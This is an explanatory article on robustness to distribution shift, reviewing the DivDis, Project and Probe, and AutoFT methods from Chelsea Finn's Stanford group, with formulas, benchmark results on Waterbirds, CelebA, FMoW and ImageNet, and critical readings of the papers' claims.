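# Project and Probe and AutoFT: Yoonho Lee's later coauthored work on robustness to distribution shift

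## Distribution shift, underspecified data and Diversify and Disambiguate

Project and Probe and AutoFT are methods for adapting a pretrained machine-learning model to a task when the data it will be used on differ from the available training data. Both come from Chelsea Finn's research group at Stanford University, and group member Yoonho Lee coauthored both papers. They follow DivDis, a method Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) presented in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis is based on the premise that several rules often fit the training data equally well, so a little extra data should be enough to choose among them.

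Lee is the first author of *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which appeared as a preprint on 7 February 2022 and at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses plentiful training data to pick out a small set of features and then needs only a few labels from the new setting. Its authors are, in order, Annie S. Chen, Lee, Amrith Setlur, Sergey Levine and Finn. Chen and Lee have asterisks beside their names, which usually mark equal contribution. The paper was a spotlight poster at ICLR in 2024. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the training objective itself. Its authors are Caroline Choi, Lee, Chen, Allan Zhou, Aditi Raghunathan and Finn, with asterisks beside Choi and Lee.

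### Distribution shift and ways of adapting to it

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on (the source data) and the data it is used on (the target data). *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which such shifts arise naturally, and found that standard training gave substantially lower accuracy outside the training distribution on every one. Sometimes the target data come from places absent from the source data. In the Camelyon17 dataset, for example, the task is to spot tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the test patches come from a hospital not included in training. In other cases, the source and target data contain the same groups in different proportions.

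Two more WILDS datasets matter for the later methods. iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic wildlife cameras, and its test photographs come from cameras not used in training. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 onwards, and performance is measured by accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

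Work on such problems usually starts with a network already trained on a large, general collection of data. The network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels might become a list of 1,024 numbers. Linear probing leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights on data for the task. Choi and colleagues start from a known problem with fine-tuning, which is that it raises accuracy on the distribution it uses but often lowers it on others.

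### Many rules that fit, and the pull of the simplest

The running example in *Diversify and Disambiguate* is a classifier for cows and camels. Every cow in the source data stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground both get every training picture right. Held-out pictures from the same collection cannot distinguish the two rules, because they show the same pairings. The rules disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert, and a label for one such picture is enough to choose between them.

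D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The researchers trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then tested how the models behaved outside that domain. Models with matching held-out scores performed differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records.

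They distinguished underspecification from a harder condition, in which the best predictor on the training data has to use a misleading cue. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that is missing from the rest of the image, so a model that ignored it would score worse in training. Under underspecification, a good rule may be as accurate on the training data as any other, and the difficulty is to find it among the candidates.

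Lee and colleagues put this in terms of a near-optimal set. Let F be the family of predictors a network can represent and L(f) the expected loss of predictor f on the source distribution. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is

F(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

Any two predictors in the set make nearly the same predictions on source data, so source labels give no reason to prefer one over the other. The set is also far too large to search directly. Lee and colleagues therefore use unlabelled target data and treat two predictors as equivalent if they make the same prediction on every target example. This reduces an infinite collection of functions to a finite number of possible sets of predictions.

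Ordinary training favors some members of the near-optimal set over others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. When they shuffled the digits across test images, the trained networks' accuracy fell to chance, but shuffling the photographs instead did not change it. The networks had relied only on the digit, the simpler of the two features. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, did not help.

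Waterbirds is a standard test for the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of water and land birds onto water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so the background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

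A network that fails in this way may have learned what the bird looks like but give it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had information about the birds, but its last layer was using the background instead.

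Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), is linear probing with carefully chosen data. It trains a network normally, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set where all groups are equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. DFR depends on the network having kept the right features. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the correlation between the stacked digits and photographs perfect, they recovered the photograph's content much less well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) later reported in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and that using features from all the layers gave better results.

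### How DivDis works

DivDis learns several candidate rules during training and chooses among them afterwards. It uses one network with several heads, which are output layers that each make their own prediction but share the rest of the network. Most of the experiments used two heads. Each training step uses a batch of labelled source data and a batch of unlabelled target data. An ordinary classification loss for each head keeps them all accurate on the source data. A penalty computed on the target batch encourages the heads to make different predictions.

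For two heads f₁ and f₂ with predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ on the target data, the penalty is their mutual information:

MI(f₁, f₂) = KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) ).

Here p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) is the frequency of each pair of predictions, and p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) is what that frequency would be if the two heads' predictions were independent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. The penalty is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's.

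A simpler penalty that only rewarded disagreement would fail, as the cow and camel example shows. Suppose the target pictures contain cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. An animal head and a ground head then disagree on half the pictures. Each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, as independence predicts, so the mutual information is zero. A head that gives the opposite answer to the animal head on every target picture disagrees with it more often, so a reward for disagreement would rank this pair above the useful one, although both of its heads depend on the same feature. Their mutual information is log 2, about 0.69, the same as for two identical heads and the highest value possible in this case.

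A head can satisfy the independence requirement trivially by answering "cow" for every target picture, because a constant answer has zero mutual information with any other head's answers. DivDis therefore adds an optional third term, which penalises a head when its overall mix of answers on the target data strays from an expected mix, such as the proportions of labels in the source data. The full objective is a weighted sum of the three terms, and a training step takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. In a small two-dimensional test problem, the two heads first learned nearly the same boundary and separated only after they fitted the source data.

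The second stage selects one head. DivDis ranks the target examples by how strongly the heads disagree on them, asks a person to label the top few (16 in most experiments) and keeps the head that gets the most right. Random examples also work but are less efficient, since many of them are cases on which the heads agree. Lee and colleagues proved a bound for random labels. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

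m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads 30 percentage points apart and a 5% chance of a mistake, that comes to 98 labels. In practice far fewer sufficed. On the stacked digits and photographs, one label was enough when the method chose the example, and 32 when the choice was random. A person can also skip target labels altogether and inspect heat maps of the image regions each head relies on.

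### What the 2022 experiments found

The hardest tests used source data in which a spurious feature was completely correlated with the label. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues removed every training image whose background did not match the bird, and took their unlabelled data from the original validation set, which contains mismatches. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, and using target labels to pick the better of the two raised that only to 36.0%. The gain therefore came from DivDis's first stage, because without training for independence there was no good candidate to select.

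Ordinary training scored 7.0% on this task, but it had no access to target data. DFR is a fairer comparison because it also received labelled target examples, and DivDis with 4 target labels still did better than DFR with 128. DivDis had the further advantage of unlabelled target images, which had to contain the combinations missing from the source data. If every unlabelled cow had also stood on grass, there would have been no images on which the heads could disagree.

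On Camelyon17, a dataset with a natural distribution shift, DivDis used 455,954 labelled source patches and 600,030 unlabelled ones. It scored 90.4% on the unseen hospital, against 86.7% for NoisyStudent, the next-best method, which also learns from unlabelled data. The lead is modest but larger than the reported spreads of 1.8 and 1.7 points. The gain was smaller on chest X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, where many positive images show a drain inserted as treatment. For patients without a drain, who are the ones a diagnostic tool is meant to help, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

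The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is the spurious feature. Diversify and Disambiguate was compared there with JTT (Just Train Twice), which trains one model to find difficult examples and a second that gives them more weight. The outcome depended heavily on the measure used to tune each method's settings.

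| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, JTT | Waterbirds, DivDis | CelebA, JTT | CelebA, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| Tuned on average accuracy | 62.5% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

Lee and colleagues reasonably stress the second row, since tuning on worst-group accuracy requires someone to record the group of each validation example, which is often impractical. But where those records exist, DivDis trailed by 26 points on CelebA, probably because the ordinary CelebA training set is less ambiguous than the fully correlated tasks. It contains 1,387 blond men, and JTT can give such examples extra weight, while DivDis cannot. Across four CelebA tasks with complete correlations, DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy in three. In the fourth, it scored 67.1%, compared with 83.7% for Group DRO, a method that trains on the worst group's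 loss.

Another limitation is that the user has to choose the number of heads before training. Lee and colleagues tried a task in which each image combined four small pictures, one from each of four collections, all perfectly correlated with the label. The best head's accuracy on house numbers rose from 66.5% with two heads to 75.1% with four. On photographs of objects, the hardest of the four, the best head reached only 53.4% even with four heads, compared with 50% for guessing.

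## Project and Probe: orthogonal features and a few target labels

Project and Probe (Pro²) uses the source data to find a short, ranked list of features that predict the label, then uses a few labelled target examples to weight them. It does not need the pool of unlabelled target images on which DivDis's heads disagree.

An earlier workshop version, *Project with Source, Probe with Target*, explains the motivation. Many robustness methods look for causal features, such as a bird's shape. These can be hard to identify, and in some settings a shortcut such as the background predicts the label better. Pro² therefore keeps a varied set of predictive features, some of which are likely to remain useful after a shift.

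### The two steps

The pretrained network f stays fixed. The user runs every source and target image through it once and stores the embeddings, which have length D (1,024 in the main experiments). All later training is linear and takes so little compute that Chen and colleagues completed nearly 30,000 training runs within 24 hours on four ordinary processors.

The "project" step learns d directions in the embedding space, Π₁ to Π_d. Each direction is a list of D weights, and the weighted sum of an embedding's numbers gives one new feature. The first direction is simply the best linear classifier for the source labels. The second is the best one at right angles to the first, and each later direction must be orthogonal to all those before it:

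Πᵢ = argmin E_source[ L(Πᵢ · f(x), y) ], subject to Πᵢ ⊥ Πⱼ for all j < i.

Here L is the classification loss on an image x with label y, and E_source is the average over source data. If the first direction in the cow and camel example mostly tracks the ground, the second must predict the label from something else, and the animal is an obvious candidate. Real directions may not match such clear concepts. Orthogonality also applies to the weights, not the predictions, so two orthogonal directions can still give correlated scores.

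The "probe" step fits a linear classifier g to the d projected features, using only the labelled target data:

g = argmin E_target[ L(g(Π f(x)), y) ].

The result is still a linear classifier on the original embedding, but it must be a linear combination of the d directions. If d equals D, the probe can represent any classifier that ordinary linear probing can.

The first formula describes directions learned one after another. The published code, which covers two-class problems, instead trains them all together for 100 steps, with the same loss for each. After every step it restores orthogonality with a QR decomposition, a standard procedure for turning a set of vectors into orthogonal ones. This preserves the formula's ranking, because it leaves the first direction unchanged and removes from each later direction any overlap with the ones before it.

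Without the QR step, every direction would be trained on the same objective and would tend towards the same solution. Chen and colleagues tested this variant and found that it often learned only the shortcut. That was good enough under some mild shifts, where the shortcut still worked, but it failed under more severe ones.

### Missing features and scarce labels

Keeping few directions risks discarding something the target task needs. Keeping many means fitting many weights to very few examples. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that contains both risks. Let w* be the best linear classifier for the target data, P_d the projection onto the space spanned by the d kept directions, and M the number of target labels. With high probability, the extra loss of the fitted classifier compared with w* is at most of the order of

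‖(I − P_d) w*‖ + √(d/M),

plus a term that shrinks as M grows and does not depend on d. The first part is the bias, the length of the portion of w* that lies outside the kept directions. It falls to zero when d reaches D. The second part is the variance, which depends on the number of directions and labels but not on the size of the shift. When there is no shift, the first source direction is already the best target classifier, so one direction is enough.

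The theory is less informative about how good the learned directions are. Chen and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same mean in the source and target data but a different shape. A corollary relates the bias to the KL divergence between source and target, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as d grows, but they state it for random projections. Their result for the learned directions bounds the bias by what the first direction alone leaves out, so it doesn't estimate how much each additional direction helps. The evidence that learned directions are better than random ones therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

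*Project with Source, Probe with Target* also called the learned projection optimal for classification "in an information-theoretic sense", but the full proof supports a narrower claim. Under certain assumptions, including that the two classes look similar along every direction, the learned directions maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between the features and the label. This bound is within a constant of the true value, but mutual information with a two-valued label cannot exceed log 2, so the gap could be as large as the mutual information itself.

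With d = 1, the Gaussian model leads back to a classical method. The first direction is then the one found by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates two classes along a single line:

Π₁ ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means and Σ is their shared covariance. LDA gives most weight to measurements on which the classes are far apart relative to their spread. Pro² adds further directions, which matter when the spread is different in the target data.

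### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has 1,024 dimensions, of which two separate the classes and the other 1,022 are independent noise. The class means differ by 1 in each of those two dimensions. In the source data their variances are 0.1 and 1, so the first dimension separates the classes better. In the target data the variances are swapped, so the second does. There are 32 target labels.

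LDA divides each difference in means by the variance, which gives (10, 1) for the source and (1, 10) for the target. Scaled to length 1, these become roughly (0.995, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.995). The first learned direction relies almost entirely on the first dimension, and the part of the target classifier perpendicular to it has length 0.98. If the classes are equally common, this direction classifies 95% of source examples correctly but only 71% of target examples, compared with 95% for the best target classifier.

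The second direction must be orthogonal to the first and still predict the source label. The noise dimensions don't help predict that label, so the second direction is roughly (−0.10, 0.995). Together, the two directions span both useful dimensions, so the bias drops to zero. The probe can reproduce the best target classifier by giving the first direction a weight of 0.20 and the second a weight of 0.98.

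| Directions kept | Bias | Variance, √(d/32) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 learned | 0.98 | 0.18 | 1.16 |
| 2 learned | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 random | about 1 | 0.25 | about 1.25 |
| All 1,024 | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

These figures ignore the constants in the bound, so they are useful for comparing the options but are not error rates. A classifier on the full embedding would need 16,384 labels to reduce its variance term to 0.25. Two random directions have the same variance as two learned ones, but they almost certainly miss the two dimensions that matter.

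The example suits Pro² because the dimension that matters most in the target data also predicts the source label, though weakly. If the class means were the same along that dimension in the source data, the source labels would give no reason to rank it above the noise.

### Results on six datasets

Chen and colleagues compared Pro² with three other ways of using an embedding. Random projection replaces the learned directions with random orthogonal ones. DFR here means linear probing on the full embedding. The third method, published by Damien Teney and colleagues in 2021, trains a set of classifiers and penalises pairs whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input. All results are averages over 10 runs.

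Project and Probe builds three target sets for Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task. The "spurious" set contains only images that follow the misleading correlation, the "minority" set contains only images that break it, and the "balanced" set has equal numbers from every group. Pro² has its clearest accuracy advantage on the balanced sets.

| Target labels per class | Waterbirds, random | Waterbirds, DFR | Waterbirds, Pro² | CelebA, random | CelebA, DFR | CelebA, Pro² |
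|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.9% | 82.4% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 60.1% | 77.4% |
| 8 | 87.8% | 86.8% | 94.2% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 78.2% |
| 32 | 92.9% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 72.3% | 79.4% |
| 128 | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 81.8% |

With two labels per class, Pro² beat DFR by 11.7 points on Waterbirds and 17.3 on CelebA. Its leads shrank to 0.4 and 3.4 points with 128 labels per class. The bound predicts this narrowing, because the reduction in variance from using fewer features matters less as the number of labels grows.

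High accuracy on the minority sets does not show that a classifier has learned to recognise birds or hair colour. Every waterbird in the Waterbirds minority set is on land and every landbird is on water, so a classifier can predict the label perfectly by reversing what it learned about backgrounds. The same is true of gender in CelebA. A classifier trained only on CelebA's source data scored 22.6% on the minority set, so giving the opposite answer every time would have scored 77.4%. With two labels per class, Pro² reached 89.1% on that set and DFR 84.8%, both far above their scores on the balanced set, where gender does not help predict the label. Reversing a shortcut works well if the only goal is accuracy on that target distribution. With 32 labels per class, DFR scored higher than Pro² on the CelebA minority set, 94.5% to 93.4%.

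Chen and colleagues also checked which features Pro² finds, but the same problem affects this check. They fitted one reference classifier to the spurious images in Waterbirds, to represent the background, and another to the minority images, to represent the bird. The earliest directions Pro² learned were closer to the background classifier. A small number of directions captured both classifiers, while a random basis needed many more. However, the classifier fitted to the minority images may also rely partly on the background, with its association with the label reversed.

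### Larger datasets and the headline figure

Living17 and FMoW are harder tests because they have more classes. Living17 has 17 animal categories, and its target images show different subpopulations of the same categories. The target images for FMoW, a satellite-image dataset, came from Africa.

| Target labels per class | Living17, DFR | Living17, Pro² | FMoW, DFR | FMoW, Pro² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
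| 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

Pro² came first in every column of this comparison, but its lead over DFR was always less than 5 points. The abstract by Chen and colleagues reports improvements of 5–15% over earlier methods such as linear probing. That claim covers "four datasets, with multiple distribution shift settings for each", which fits Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and the collages of four small pictures, but not Living17 or FMoW. *Project with Source, Probe with Target* had already reported the same range for eight distribution shift settings. This range fairly summarizes the low-label results on the balanced Waterbirds and CelebA sets, but it is too optimistic as a forecast for a new task with many classes.

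Even one label per class can mean labelling many images. FMoW has 62 classes, so the smallest target set in that experiment contains 62 labelled images. With that set, Pro² classified only about a fifth of the test images correctly.

Target labels had little room to help on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, because training on source data alone already gave 93.1% accuracy at the unseen hospital. Pro² raised this to 93.5%. The largest gains came on shifts researchers had constructed. In the collages, for example, only one of the four pictures still predicts the label in the target data. When that picture showed clothing, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 85.0%.

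### How many features to keep

The experiments with different values of d broadly match the theory. On the spurious sets of Waterbirds and CelebA, where the source correlation still holds, a single direction worked best. On the minority sets and the harder collages, accuracy was highest with more directions and more labels. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial Gaussian data with 20 dimensions. One direction was enough when source and target matched, but the most severe shift required all 20, so the projection did not reduce the dimension.

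Teney and colleagues' method did well under some milder shifts, but under severe ones it failed to reach high accuracy even with a large target set. Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of variety in its features. Pro² did better on average on three of the four datasets where they compared the two methods.

Principal component analysis (PCA), like Pro², reduces the features to a short list of orthogonal directions, but it picks those along which the data vary most, without using the source labels. With two target labels per class on the balanced CelebA set, PCA features gave 61.4% accuracy and Pro² gave 76.5%. Much of Pro²'s benefit therefore comes from using the source labels, not just from reducing the number of features.

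Work on language models also gives reason for caution, because it shows that a new set of features can make a classifier less robust. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on these features with plain logistic regression on eight datasets whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, sometimes by being in another language. The classifiers built on sparse features often generalised worse. They received no labels from the shifted data, so this is not a test of Pro².

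### The comparison with DivDis

The ICLR version's appendix compares Pro² with DivDis and with D-BAT, another method that trains models to disagree on unlabelled target data. All three received the same number of target labels, and DivDis and D-BAT also had unlabelled target images. The figures are for the balanced sets.

| Target labels per class | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Waterbirds, Pro² | CelebA, D-BAT | CelebA, DivDis | CelebA, Pro² |
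|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.1% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| 32 | 92.3% | 93.0% | 92.7% | 78.5% | 77.7% | 80.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Pro² at least matches the other two without needing unlabelled data. That is reasonable, but the table is weak evidence that Pro² is more accurate. Pro² leads DivDis by 2.3 points on Waterbirds with two labels per class, but its own score on what appears to be the same test differs by the same amount between this table (91.8%) and the paper's main results (94.1%), and the paper does not explain why. Its clearest advantage over DivDis is 3.1 points, on CelebA with 32 labels per class.

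### Labels outside the training set

The label counts in these experiments cover only the examples used to fit the probe. Chen and colleagues also used a labelled target validation set to choose among three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and six values of d from 1 to 1,024. They also used held-out target data to decide when to stop training. They do not give the size of the validation set, and they call tuning without such data an open problem.

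The other methods had the same help, so the comparisons between them are still informative, although Pro² had 54 combinations of settings to choose from and DFR, which has no d, had only 9. A user with only four labelled images faces a larger problem. The best d depends on how severe the shift is, which the user may not know in advance, and four images are too few to choose it reliably. Even with 100 validation images, a measured accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The experiments show that a few labels can be enough to fit the probe once someone has chosen suitable settings, but not that they are enough to choose the settings as well.

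A later paper on few-label adaptation, *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024), makes this distinction explicit. It studies CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and treats adaptation with and without a small validation set as separate settings. The shortage of labels that motivated Pro² also remains a concern. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025) argue that a handful of examples per category are too few to fit many parameters, which makes the old approach of adding a linear layer to a good feature extractor impractical. They study methods that instead update a small part of the pretrained model.

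Pro² doesn't change the pretrained model, so it can only use information already in the embedding, as with DFR. Chen and colleagues tried five pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and accuracy improved significantly with the better ones.

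## AutoFT: learning the objective used for fine-tuning

AutoFT fine-tunes the whole pretrained network, which Pro² leaves unchanged. AutoFT uses a small labelled set from another distribution to choose which losses to minimise during fine-tuning, in what proportions and at what learning rate. It never trains the model's weights on those examples.

### Robust fine-tuning before AutoFT

CLIP can classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. It embeds the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", then picks the class whose phrase is closest to the image. Choi and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, is fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In-distribution (ID) accuracy, on ImageNet's own test images, rose from 68.3% to 81.4%. Average out-of-distribution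 (OOD) accuracy, on five test sets that differ from ImageNet, fell from 58.7% to 54.8%.

Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 71.2% on ImageNet-V2, a new sample of similar photographs. But it fell from 77.7% to 66.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and from 50.0% to 37.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

Fine-tuning also changes CLIP's embeddings a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity score of 0.40 between the embeddings before and after ordinary fine-tuning, where identical sets would score 1.

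Robust fine-tuning tries to gain accuracy on the new task without losing it elsewhere. Choi and colleagues compared AutoFT with several hand-designed methods:

- L2-SP penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones.
- LP-FT does linear probing first, then fine-tunes the whole network.
- FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's original image-text objective and uses phrases that contain the labels.
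- WiSE-FT fine-tunes the model, then averages its weights with the pretrained ones.

Weight ensembling, the averaging step in WiSE-FT, also works with the other methods. The final weights are (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ are the pretrained weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights and α is between 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues tried ten values of α and kept the one with the best ID validation accuracy. On ImageNet, this raised the OOD accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning from 54.8% to 61.3% and also improved ID accuracy. It made no difference on iWildCam, a wildlife-camera dataset. In the comparison by Morelli and colleagues, weight ensembling brought the similarity score back up to 0.83.

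Choi and colleagues argue that no fixed recipe will suit every task, because the right balance depends on how the pretraining, fine-tuning and test data are related. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) later found support for this in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, where penalties on changes to a model's weights, features or outputs did not improve OOD accuracy for every version of CLIP.

### Two nested loops

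AutoFT treats the training objective as something to search for. The inner loop fine-tunes the pretrained model for a few steps with one candidate objective, a weighted sum of nine terms:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₉L₉.

Three of the terms reward correct labels: cross-entropy, the usual classification loss; hinge loss, which penalises badly wrong answers differently than cross-entropy does; and CLIP's image-text loss. Two more, entropy and confidence minimisation, affect how confident the predictions are. The other four penalise the size of the weights or their distance from the pretrained values, each measured in two ways.

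The outer loop chooses the candidates. Each one consists of nine loss weights, a learning rate, a weight decay (another setting that keeps weights small) and a random seed. The loss weights range from 0.0001 to 10, and the learning rate can be up to 100 times smaller or larger than the conventional value. After each short run, AutoFT scores the resulting model on an OOD validation set, a small labelled set from a distribution other than the training one. The goal is to find

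φ* = argmax E[ Perf( LearnAlg(φ, D_train), D_val ) ],

where φ is a candidate, LearnAlg is the fine-tuning procedure, Perf is the score and E averages over randomness in training.

A standard search algorithm, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), proposes the candidates. It divides the earlier trials into a better and a worse group and fits a probability model to each. It then favours settings that are likely under the better group's model and unlikely under the worse group's. When the search ends, AutoFT starts again from the pretrained model and does a full fine-tuning run with the best settings.

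FLYP and L2-SP are nearly special cases of this search. A large weight on the image-text loss and tiny weights on the other losses give something close to FLYP, while cross-entropy plus the squared distance from the pretrained parameters gives L2-SP.

For iWildCam and FMoW, the satellite-image dataset, Choi and colleagues ran 500 trials of 10 steps each and scored them on 1,000 images from the official OOD validation sets. iWildCam's validation and test photographs come from different cameras. For ImageNet, they ran 500 trials of 100 steps each and used validation images from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur. The paper's table of settings lists 1,000 of these images, but its description of the datasets lists 15,000.

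Ten steps at iWildCam's batch size cover only 2,560 images. The search therefore relies on settings that look good very early also being good after a full run. Choi and colleagues say that short runs worked well in practice and were necessary to limit computation.

### A toy problem with ten dimensions

Choi and colleagues illustrate the idea with artificial data. The "pretrained model" is a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of ten dimensions. The training and validation data mostly have variance 1 as well, but differ from it in the first five dimensions:

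| Dimension | Pretrained | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Fine-tuning" fits a new Gaussian q by minimising

KL(q ‖ p) + Σ wᵢ NLLᵢ(q, D).

The first term keeps q close to the pretrained distribution p. NLLᵢ, the negative log-likelihood, measures how badly q fits the training data D in dimension i. A weight near zero keeps the variance in that dimension close to 1, and a large weight pulls it towards the training value. The best solution follows the training data in dimensions 1 to 3 and ignores them in dimension 4. No weight can help in dimension 5, because the pretrained model and the training data are both wrong there.

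The search correctly gave dimension 4 the lowest weight. When Choi and colleagues replaced the ten weights with their average, the model fit the training data much too closely. OOD performance suffered because using a variance of 0.001 where the true value is 1 lowers the log-likelihood by about 496 per example, while using 1 where the true value is 0.001 lowers it by only about 3. Separate weights helped only when the pretrained distribution was informative.

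The toy problem is only loosely analogous to AutoFT. Each weight in the toy problem controls one dimension of the data, so the search can switch off exactly the misleading part. AutoFT's nine weights apply to the whole network. They can change how close the network stays to its pretrained parameters or how confident its predictions are, but none of them corresponds to a particular feature, such as the background of a photograph.

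### Results and the role of ObjectNet

AutoFT had the best OOD score on all three main benchmarks. The figures below are for the ViT-B/16 model without weight ensembling. ImageNet scores are accuracy, and FMoW's OOD scores are worst-region accuracy. iWildCam uses macro F1, which scores each species on both missed animals and false alarms, then averages across species.

| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
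|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 48.6 | 35.3 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| AutoFT | 81.8 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 67.1 | 42.3 |

AutoFT beat FLYP on OOD data by 1.3 points on ImageNet, 2.7 on iWildCam and 1.0 on FMoW, but scored 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on ID data. The iWildCam result is the most convincing, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap on FMoW. With weight ensembling, AutoFT still led FLYP by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 2.2 on iWildCam.

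Most of the ImageNet gain comes from a single test set, ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Accuracy without ensembling | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | 72.1% | 73.5% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 58.2% |
| FLYP | 73.0% | 71.4% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 58.7% |
| AutoFT | 73.1% | 72.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

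AutoFT leads FLYP by 4.8 points on ObjectNet and by at most 1.0 on any other set. Across the other four sets, AutoFT averages 61.0%, LP-FT 60.9% and FLYP 60.5%. With ensembling, AutoFT's average lead over FLYP on those four sets is 0.2 points. Choi and colleagues do not explain why ObjectNet is different. They write that AutoFT leads FLYP by 3.0 points and ranks first in nine of ten comparisons, but their table shows a 1.3-point lead and first place among the fine-tuned models in eight.

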